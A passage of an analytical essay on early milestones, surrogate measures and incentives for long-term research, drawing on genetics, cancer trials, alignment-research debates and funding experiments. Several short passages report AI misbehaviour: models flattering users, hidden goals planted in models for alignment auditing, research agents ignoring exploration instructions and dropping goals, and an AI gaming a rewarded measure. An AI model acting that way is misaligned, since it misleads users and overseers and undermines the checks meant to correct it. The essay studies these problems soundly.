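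The danger is greater for plans that take a long time to show their value. In the example with five projects, a lone searcher gives up 1.8 to try an unknown project and gains 0.6 in each later period, so the attempt is worthwhile if more than three periods follow. Suppose instead that it takes seven periods to learn what an unknown project is worth, and that the project yields 2.2 per period in the meantime. Trying it now loses 7 × 1.8 = 12.6. A lone searcher would need more than 21 further periods to recover this, while the group of five would need only five. If the number of further periods falls between these two figures, the group would benefit from the attempt, but no member would make it alone.

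This problem need not arise when AI agents all work for one overseer, because the overseer can send some of them to unpromising places and it doesn't matter which agent finds the answer. The problem comes back if training rewards each agent for its own results, or if the agents work for competing companies. Copies of the same model might also all favour the same project from the start, which would narrow the search even without early results. Hoelzemann and colleagues studied only people, so their results don't show how AI agents would behave.

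In their model, everyone also learns exactly what a project is worth. A milestone is only a sign of a plan's value, so people could stop searching because a result looked good, when they would have continued if they had known the plan's true value.

Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that organisations delay releasing intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is excellent. They also recommend funding broad surveys, such as the Human Genome Project, that don't favour one part of the search area. In their model only medium results cause harm, so agencies could still share their failures immediately. But keeping a fairly good treatment secret would harm patients, and the model leaves out that harm. The agencies could instead pay one another to explore. In the two-period example, an explorer loses 1.2 overall and the other four gain 2.4 between them, so they could compensate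 the explorer and still be better off.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

AI tools could add to the streetlight effect if they work best where data are already plentiful. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found 310,957.

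They then represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread out. Samples of AI papers spread out 4.63 percent less than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 sub-fields. Follow-on work also engaged 22 percent less with other follow-on work.

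Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. As in the streetlight model, what benefits each researcher may harm the group. C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary from the research team, attributes the narrowing to local incentives that push scientists to optimise what they already know.

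The evidence for this explanation is limited. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and scientists who already worked on popular topics with plenty of data may have been more likely to adopt AI. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so they could concentrate on a few topics without reducing the range of topics studied across science as a whole. Most of them also used older machine-learning methods. Language models can be used with far more kinds of material, so they might narrow research less, or they might narrow it more by giving everyone similar suggestions.

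### The charge against alignment research

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the parable of the streetlight to criticise his own field. He claims that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He largely assumes this and tries to explain how it happened.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. In his example, Alice, a newcomer, works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone could have tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and changes subject. Bob works on AI debate and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their work is useful. Wentworth adds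 that many researchers "flinch" from a problem when they can't see where to start, and afterwards find reasons for working on an easier one.

This problem differs from the one in the genetics study. Hoelzemann's searchers know that something better may exist but leave others to look for it, so paying them to explore would help. Bob's funders can't tell how much his work is worth, and offering more money for important work would not help them judge it. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see how to approach the hard problems, and giving them a community of their own.

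Wentworth concedes that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so his model can't show that the field is working on the wrong problems. Easy problems may also lead to hard ones. Language models improved through many modest steps, and a researcher who tried to build today's systems directly in 2014 would probably have failed. Alignment research might progress in the same way, but only if Bob's work can lead to what Alice gave up on.

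Wei Dai distinguishes safety problems that decision-makers can see (legible) from those they can't (illegible), and makes the stronger claim that solving legible problems can do harm. Suppose a company will release a system once it has solved every problem its leaders can see, which will take four years, while a problem they can't see would take six. The company then releases the system two years before the hidden problem is solved. If extra researchers solve the visible problems in two years, that gap grows to four. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

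The argument depends on leaders waiting for the visible problems to be solved before they release the system. If they would release it on the same date anyway, solving a visible problem makes it safer. Solving some visible problems may also help solve hidden ones, a counterargument that Dai attributes to Paul Christiano. In response, Dai questions how far the hidden problems depend on the visible ones, and asks whether it would be safer and more valuable to work on even less visible problems. The risk is greatest if an overseer with a list of safety milestones treats passing them all as proof that nothing else is wrong.

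### A number for progress

Others think alignment research has too little measurement. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complains that researchers can't tell which approaches are working, that newcomers don't know what to do, and that the field relies on the opinions of a few prominent people who disagree with one another.

Marks proposes a measure for alignment auditing, the branch of the field that looks for hidden goals and bad habits in AI systems. Researchers deliberately train a model to have a flaw, and an AI agent tries to discover it. They repeat this many times, with and without a new tool, to see how much the tool improves the agent's success rate. At the moment, someone who invents a way of comparing two versions of a model might try it on a few models and see whether the results look sensible. Under Marks's proposal, they would have to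 show that it helps an agent find flaws.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. Before Darwin, nobody could have listed the problems in biology that evolution would solve. Ngo argues that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they could not have known which number mattered. He thinks that a bad measure is worse than none, and that junior researchers should be unsure what to work on in a field this confusing.

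Marks agreed about bad measures but replied that Ngo had not shown this one to be bad. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight, as physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945. This is a strong reply for insights that help to find flaws, because a tool can pass the test however it works. An auditor with a new theory of how AI systems form goals could win without anyone approving the theory first. The reply is weaker for a theory that will take ten years to produce a tool, or one that shows auditing to be the wrong approach.

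The number may also not measure the right thing. Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supported the proposal, worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Today's models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply provoking them into misbehaving works well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. Fabien Roger expected most tools to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never, which would make small improvements in the average unimportant.

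Marks himself listed serious gaps. Only one high-quality test existed for open-ended audits, and building its flawed model had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of full-time work. He also warned that tools might learn to find planted flaws but miss natural ones. He suggested adding models whose faults people discovered after release, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

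### Starting with the research people can check

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: research that improves a metric, research that people evaluate through experiments, as in most of science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He suggests first automating experimental alignment research, which is easier to check, and then using very large amounts of it to make conceptual research easier to evaluate.

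For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, including ways no human has thought of. The researchers could also study these systems' inner workings to find out when the systems' judgement is trustworthy. People would then rely on these methods when an AI proposed a theory or overall strategy that no experiment could test in time.

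This answers Wentworth only if the methods still work on questions without known answers. Experimenters usually check a supervision method on questions where they know the answer, and Carlsmith accepts that this is harder in fields like philosophy, where experts disagree about what good work looks like. People may also need major conceptual advances before they can safely automate even the first stage, though Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating work without clear measures of success, because they need to in fields such as biology and business.

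So far, AI has improved much faster at work that people can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can automatically check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Carlsmith's plan might therefore get through its first stage quickly but run into trouble at the second.

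Recent tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggest the same. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to the judgement that Carlsmith's second stage requires.

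In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

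The study covers only two cases, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so it can't show how common this is. Newer models, or different software around the models, might do better. But the agents gave up on their ambitious plans without any overseer demanding an early result. So an agency that dropped its milestones might still receive few late-value plans from such agents, or the agents might abandon those plans after a discouraging first week. Telling the agents to explore for longer might not be enough, because these agents ignored their instructions about how long to explore.

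## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes: cancer trials

A company that develops a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients survive longer. For some cancers, regulators instead accept a surrogate measure, an early measurement that researchers believe predicts survival. Cancer research therefore offers a rare chance to measure how much long-term work companies neglect when results come late, and whether an early measure leads them to do more of it.

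### Three years or eighteen

Nobody can observe how long a trial would have taken if no company ever started it, so Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used patients' survival time as a stand-in for trial length. A trial can show whether a drug helps much sooner when most patients die within months than when most live for many years.

Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, show how much longer a trial can take when patients survive longer. One tested a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. About 20 percent of patients with it survive for five years. The trial followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years. The other tested a treatment for localised cancer, which about 80 percent of patients survive for five years. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years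 and took 18 years. A company paid for the first trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for the second.

Budish and colleagues then counted the trials in a large registry from 1973 to 2011.

| Purpose of the trial | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has come back | Very low | 17,679 |
| Treat metastatic cancer | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
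| Treat localised cancer | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | 523 |

They also compared 201 groups of patients, defined by cancer type and stage. Groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lost to cancer, made little difference.

### The wait or the science?

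Early-stage cancers might attract fewer trials because scientists have fewer promising ideas for treating them. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system. Doctors can tell from blood counts and similar measures whether a drug is working, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts these measures as surrogates for later outcomes. In a sample of approved drugs, 92 percent of approvals for these cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 percent for other cancers.

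Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. The deadliest blood cancers had no more trials than other equally deadly cancers, which suggests that blood cancers are not simply easier to study. The surrogate made a difference only where it saved a lot of time. Any rival explanation would need to include a reason why the science was more promising for the less deadly blood cancers in particular.

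Even so, a funder who cared only about patients would also prefer quick projects, since a cure that arrives sooner helps more people. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. However, the registry did not name a sponsor for about half of all trials, and public funders may have been deliberately filling gaps that companies left. The comparison is therefore good evidence that companies neglect long projects more than public funders do, but it doesn't establish how much more.

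The history of cancer prevention supports the same conclusion. The FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six relied on a surrogate outcome or a publicly funded trial. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, instead of waiting to see whether they prevented the cancer itself.

### An early measure that helped long-term research

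In blood cancers, an early measure made plans whose benefits appear late more attractive, contrary to what critics of early measures expect. Without it, the FDA would have waited for survival data rather than approve a drug because its design looked promising. This case therefore supports milestones when the overseer would otherwise insist on the final outcome. It is much weaker evidence for cases where the overseer would otherwise let a plan run on trust.

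The extra trials seem to have helped patients. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the deadlier and the less deadly blood cancers, but for other cancers it improved mostly among the deadliest.

Budish and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how many years of life were lost because of long trials. They fitted a line that predicted each blood cancer's five-year survival rate in 2003 from its rate in 1973, then applied the same line to the other cancers. On average, it predicted a rate 13.2 percentage points higher than the actual one. In their data, raising five-year survival from 0 to 100 percent corresponded to 8.1 more years of life, so the gap corresponded to 8.1 × 0.132 = 1.07 years per patient. They did this calculation for each type and stage of cancer and multiplied by the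 number of Americans diagnosed with it in 2003. The total was about 890,000 life-years for that one year's patients.

At $100,000 per life-year, that is $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate also assumes that other cancers could have had surrogates as good as blood counts, and that research on those cancers would have been as successful. Even an unbiased funder would do more research if trials were quicker, so the estimate doesn't measure the harm done by companies' bias towards short projects.

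Finding a good surrogate can itself be a project whose value appears late. Most modern heart drugs reached the market because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, which trials can show much sooner than a reduction in deaths. The Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades with public funding, first identified high levels of both as major risk factors. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the study, since its competitors would have gained just as much. The same problem keeps Hoelzemann's searchers from exploring.

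### Patents and impatient companies

A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies normally apply for one before they start trials in patients. An 18-year trial therefore leaves about two years in which to sell the drug without competition, and a 3-year trial leaves 17.

In the model that Budish and colleagues use, δ is the weight that society gives to a benefit one year later, after allowing for the chance that a better drug replaces this one. If the trial takes t years and competitors copy the drug as soon as the patent ends, the company has a monopoly for this share of the drug's useful life:

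1 − δ^(20 − t).

With an illustrative δ of 0.95, the share is 58 percent after a 3-year trial and 10 percent after an 18-year trial. If the company gives each later year another 5 percent less weight than society does, its monopoly is worth only 36 percent of the drug's useful life after the 3-year trial and 4 percent after the 18-year trial. This raises the shorter trial's advantage from about six to one to nearly ten to one.

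Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the neglect of long trials comes from patents and how much from impatience. Starting a drug's patent when it goes on sale would remove only the patent problem, while subsidies for long trials could offset both.

A health agency's AI has no patent to lose, so the size of the effect in cancer research is a poor guide to what would happen there. But an AI can favor early rewards if its training discounts late ones, and a research team whose contract ends in year five is in much the same position as a company whose patent is running out. In both cases, a trusted early measure could bring the reward early enough to count.

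### When the measure improved and more patients died

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are at greater risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide can suppress these beats, so it seemed plausible that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with a placebo and included only patients who had passed an early test: their extra beats had already responded to one of the trial's drugs.

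After an average of ten months, 7.7 percent of patients taking the two drugs had died, compared with 3.0 percent of those taking a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. The drugs also caused deaths in some way that the beats did not reveal. The trial exposed the mistake within a year because the harm came quickly. In a ten-year programme, an equally misleading milestone could look like success for most of the decade.

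### Cancer drugs that did not lengthen life

Surrogates for cancer drugs have a mixed record too. Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then has to run further trials to confirm that benefit.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved in this way between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received the drugs for these uses during early access. Only 45 percent got a drug for a use in which it lengthened survival, and 17 percent got one for a use that was later withdrawn. Two common surrogates for cancer drugs, how often tumours shrink and how long patients go before the disease gets worse,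 have at most a weak to moderate link with survival.

*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier analysis with similar results, in which two thirds of cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012 relied on a surrogate. After 4.5 years on the market, 86 percent of those had an unknown effect on survival or had failed to show any gain.

A few drugs did a great deal of good, so the number of failures doesn't show whether accelerated approval was worthwhile. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave Medicare patients 76,164 more years of life, 68 percent of them from three approvals. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year, well above the $100,000 per life-year that Budish and colleagues used. But this calculation includes only the benefit of getting these drugs sooner. It leaves out any drugs that companies developed only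 because a surrogate made the trial short enough, which is the benefit Budish and colleagues were trying to measure.

Under accelerated approval, a provisional measure can also become the final one. Naci and colleagues report that nearly half of the drug uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trials. In more than half of all cases, the evidence meant to confirm the benefit was another surrogate.

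### What a good surrogate requires

An early measure can correlate with a late outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it. Men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA doesn't make the cancer progress, so a drug might lower it without helping patients. A similar dispute arose over Alzheimer's disease in 2013, when two FDA officials discussed accepting new surrogates for early treatment and the New York Times editorial board sharply criticised the idea.

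In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing whether the patient received the treatment should not help them predict the outcome. The heart drugs failed this test, since patients who took them were more likely to die than researchers would have predicted from the drop in their irregular heartbeats.

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with older data on people whose long-term outcomes are known, and calculate the average outcome Y for people with early results s and background characteristics x:

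μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This is the surrogate index. In a new experiment, researchers calculate it for everyone and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose a treatment for early Alzheimer's raises a memory score by 2 points and lowers a harmful protein by 10 units. Suppose also that, in a simple linear model of the older data, each extra memory point predicts 0.4 more healthy years and each one-unit drop in the protein predicts 0.05 more. The estimated benefit is then 2 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.3 healthy years.

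The method depends on three assumptions:

- The experiment compares like with like, for example by assigning the treatment at random.
- The treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures (Prentice's condition).
- The early measures predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the older data.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They used data from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. The table shows what they would have concluded at various times if they had not known the nine-year result.

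| Data available | Average effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Assuming that the first 18 months were typical would have overestimated the programme's effect by more than 80 percent, because the effect faded later. The index allowed for this fading, and its estimate was very close to the actual effect. With nine months of data or less, its estimate was too low, and a direct test showed that the early measures had not yet captured the programme's full effect.

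Athey and colleagues could run that test only because they had all nine years of data. Without long-term outcomes from the experiment, the data cannot show whether the three assumptions hold. If Prentice's condition fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data cannot rule out any long-term effect, however large or harmful. An overseer who is confident that the treatment's effect by other routes is no larger than an amount c can still conclude that the estimate is off by no more than c.

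*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden influence on both the early measures and the outcome can also bias the index. Motivated people, for example, may find jobs sooner and keep them longer. The index would then attribute the effect of motivation to early employment, and overrate a programme that pushed everyone into any available job. In the worst case, it would predict a benefit from something harmful. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to correct for such influences.

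### A plan with no predecessors

Online companies are unusually well placed to validate surrogates because the largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed that a change rarely helps in the short run but hurts in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

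The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook switched off some of its measures against low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

Even when early results point in the same direction as late ones, how a company uses them matters. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business that wanted to increase its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from early results, were indistinguishable from the actual 18-month effect. But when the researchers chose whom to target by directly maximising revenue over the first one to six months, they did not detectably improve on the business's existing approach.

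The experts preferred surrogates based on past experiments to those based on observing users. But surrogates based on experiments require a large and representative collection of long experiments, which few platforms have. The experts also warned that the simplest surrogate, the short-term version of the outcome, can do badly for new products and radical changes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

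Showing that a surrogate is reliable takes a large number of past cases, which is discouraging for anyone planning a decade ahead. If a surrogate had correctly predicted whether a plan would help in all 20 cases checked, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After three correct results out of three, it could be as high as 63 percent. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 cases without a mistake, all of which would have to resemble the new plan.

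A new kind of AI plan has no such cases. For example, the origins plan would treat Alzheimer's based on a theory nobody has used before, so earlier drug trials can't show whether its milestones predict success. An AI can also make a surrogate that used to work unreliable. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so clicks stop predicting purchases. If the agency rewards an AI for improving a measure, the AI may find ways to raise it that never occurred in the data the agency used to validate the measure.

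The agency can still do part of the work early. If older studies stored blood samples from healthy volunteers and recorded who later developed Alzheimer's, researchers could check within months whether the plan's blood test predicts the disease. This check would not show whether a treatment that improves the test result also prevents the disease. To find that out, they would need several treatments with known long-term effects on Alzheimer's, including some that prevented it.

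## Tolerating early failure and keeping the right to stop

If the health agency trusts no early measure, it can still adopt the origins plan and review it in year three. The plan will probably have few results to show by then. The agency has to decide whether a disappointing review should end the plan, and whether it should count against the proposer. A proposer who expects to be penalized for early failure will suggest a safer plan.

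*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of familiar ones. The benefits of exploration come later, are less certain, and often appear far from the people who did the work. An organisation that learns from its results therefore improves at exploitation faster than at exploration. March argues that this helps the organisation in the short run but can destroy it in the long run.

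### Paying for late success

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how a funder should pay someone when it wants them to explore. The person works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period they can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing useful, and the funder sees only the results.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned this model into a game about prospecting for gold. Mountain 1 yields 100 nuggets half of the time. Mountain 2 has a 35 percent chance of being rich, in which case it yields 100 every time, and otherwise it yields nothing. A player who starts on Mountain 2 learns which it is and can switch to Mountain 1 if it is poor. On average, the two strategies yield:

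- Mountain 1 twice: 50 + 50 = 100
- Mountain 2 first: 35 + (35 + 0.65 × 50) = 102.5

Exploring loses 15 nuggets in the first period and gains 17.5 in the second. A player who keeps 10 percent of everything earns only 0.25 more by exploring, which doesn't cover the higher cost of working on Mountain 2. If the player instead keeps 10 percent of the second period's gold and none of the first's, early failure doesn't reduce their pay, and exploring is the best choice. A funder who paid a share of both periods' gold would have to offer 27 percent to get the same result.

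Thirty people played the game. When they earned a share from both periods, 9 started on Mountain 2, compared with 24 when only the second period counted. But tolerating early failure is a poor policy when there is little worth exploring. When Mountain 2 had just a 5 percent chance of being rich, 17 of the 30 stayed at home in the first period if they were paid only for the second. The funder's expected profit was then 59 nuggets, compared with 76 under ordinary profit sharing.

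The best contract in Manso's model rewards late success and may pay for early failure. In his example, people who try the new method fail at first 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those who use the familiar one. Early failure is therefore some evidence that a person tried the new method rather than the familiar one. But people who do nothing useful fail 75 percent of the time, so the funder must also pay enough for later success to discourage idleness.

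The funder has to commit to these terms in advance. If it can promise pay for only one period at a time, it may be unable to get anyone to explore, because rewarding early success encourages people to use the familiar method and rewarding early failure encourages them to idle. Threatening to stop a project after an early failure discourages idling but makes the familiar method more attractive. The funder should therefore stop projects more readily than the early results alone would justify if idling is the stronger temptation, and less readily if the familiar method is.

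### A test with lemonade stands

In their main experiment, Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell elsewhere. The best location was the school, but it required a different recipe. Players who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other things, such as the price and the sugar, just to match the profit they could already earn.

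The table shows what players did under five pay schemes.

| Pay | Rounds 1–10 spent away from the business district | Players at the school in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if early profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

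Players on a fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they had no financial reason to search carefully. Only 55 percent of them kept a careful record of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those who earned a share of late profits.

Average profits over the first ten rounds were similar under the first three schemes, so a check at that point would not have shown which was best. Players under the scheme that rewarded late profits made higher profits than the others only when they began to use what they had learned.

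The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of rewarding late profits. Ederer and Manso note that this effect depends on their having chosen a threshold that players could reach without leaving the business district. That threshold resembles a milestone that the drug-trial plan would pass easily and the origins plan might miss. Compensation increased exploration, but its effect on who found the school is less certain. The last column leaves out players whose games ended early. When the researchers counted everyone's choice after round ten, compensation made no statistically significant difference.

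Players might have taken their pay scheme as a hint about whether to explore, so in a further test they saw two schemes and rolled a die to determine which one they got. Of those who got a share of late profits, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those who got a share of all profits. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about ten-year plans is that players saw their profit after every round, so they could quickly tell whether a new location was promising.

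### Scientists with time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH awarded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it and had strong evidence within four years. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work later won a Nobel Prize. But Capecchi thought the NIH would have ended his funding if the evidence had come too late.

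*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared NIH-funded scientists with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which lets scientists change direction and tolerates early failure. HHMI usually appoints investigators for five years and renews them at least once, while a typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.

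Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career age, earlier funding and highly cited papers. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

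HHMI appointment was associated with 39 percent more papers overall and nearly twice as many among the most cited 1 percent in the life sciences. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking greater risks. Their output began to diverge from the comparison group's only after four or five years, so a comparison in year three would have found no benefit.

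Even after matching on past work, HHMI's judges may have picked scientists who were about to try something bold anyway. Universities nominate candidates, which makes it less likely that adventurous scientists applied more often, but the judges still chose among the nominees. HHMI also gave its investigators generous funding, detailed feedback and prestige. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The results are stronger evidence for the whole programme than for tolerance of failure by itself.

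The package included the right to stop funding. HHMI ended about 16 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists' achievements predicted whether they passed the second review but not the first. Those who lost their appointment got two more years of funding while they looked for money elsewhere. Like HHMI, the agency could give the origins plan a lenient first review and a stricter second one.

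### The case for stopping projects

A funder that won't stop projects may turn down the most radical ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, argue that tolerating early failure encourages people to propose bold projects but makes funders less willing to pay for them. A long shot can be worth starting only if the funder may abandon it, as the 8 percent version of plan B showed.

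Their model also includes the proposer's dislike of being stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 2 to begin and 10 to finish, and has a 20 percent chance of a good early result. The proposer loses 3 if stopped, perhaps in reputation. The table shows the expected net value to the funder and proposer together.

| Project | Expected payoff after a good early result | Expected payoff after a bad early result | If the funder always continues | If the funder stops after a bad result |
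|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 26 | 9 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Radical | 50 | 0 | −2 | 3.6 |

The steady project is worthwhile only if the funder commits to continuing, and the radical one only if the funder is free to stop. In general, the funder and proposer together do better with freedom to stop when the loss it avoids is larger than what the proposer loses by being stopped. After a bad result, finishing the radical project loses 10, while finishing the steady one loses 1.

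A funder that could choose terms for each project would use both approaches. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider funders that need one policy or reputation for everything they support. If most proposers fear being stopped, all funders may promise tolerance to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the radical project, even if its proposer would accept the risk of being stopped. If fewer projects are stopped, being stopped could also become more shameful, which would strengthen the demand for tolerance. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this explains why radical startups are scarce in Europe and Japan, but their evidence is anecdotal.

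Their argument is weaker against late-value plans than it first appears. They call a project radical if its early stage reveals a lot about its prospects, whether or not the project is risky. If the origins plan reveals almost nothing before year eight, the right to stop it in year three is worth almost nothing, so the agency loses little by promising to continue. The argument applies much more strongly to a version of the plan with a good blood test in year four.

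Another drawback of funding a project in stages is that money for the next stage may not be available even when the early results are good. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, show that investors who expect such a shortage shift toward less innovative firms. Giving a firm more money at the start would protect it, but the investor would lose some of the benefit of being able to stop.

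### What happened when early tests became cheap

Before 2006, launching an internet product could cost millions of dollars. Amazon's cloud service then let startups rent computing power instead of buying equipment. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) used this change to study how cheaper tests affected what investors backed.

Ewens and colleagues found that in the industries that gained most from cloud computing, the size of a startup's first investment fell by 20 percent, while the total raised by startups that survived at least three years did not change. An earlier draft of the paper, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), describes investors backing startups run by young, unproven teams. Investors' ability to stop cheaply helped people whom an investor committing more at the start might have turned away.

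The shift away from complex technologies, which are harder to test early, was relative to other fields, so it doesn't show that investors put less money into them than before. The other startups really had become cheaper to test, so the shift doesn't show that investors were biased either. A health agency choosing among AI-written plans could see a similar shift if simulations made some plans much cheaper to test than others. The origins plan would be no worse than before, but it would face stronger competition.

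### Which of these findings apply to an AI

March's observation is about the plans themselves, so it applies no matter who proposes them. Most of the other findings depend on what the proposer stands to gain or lose.

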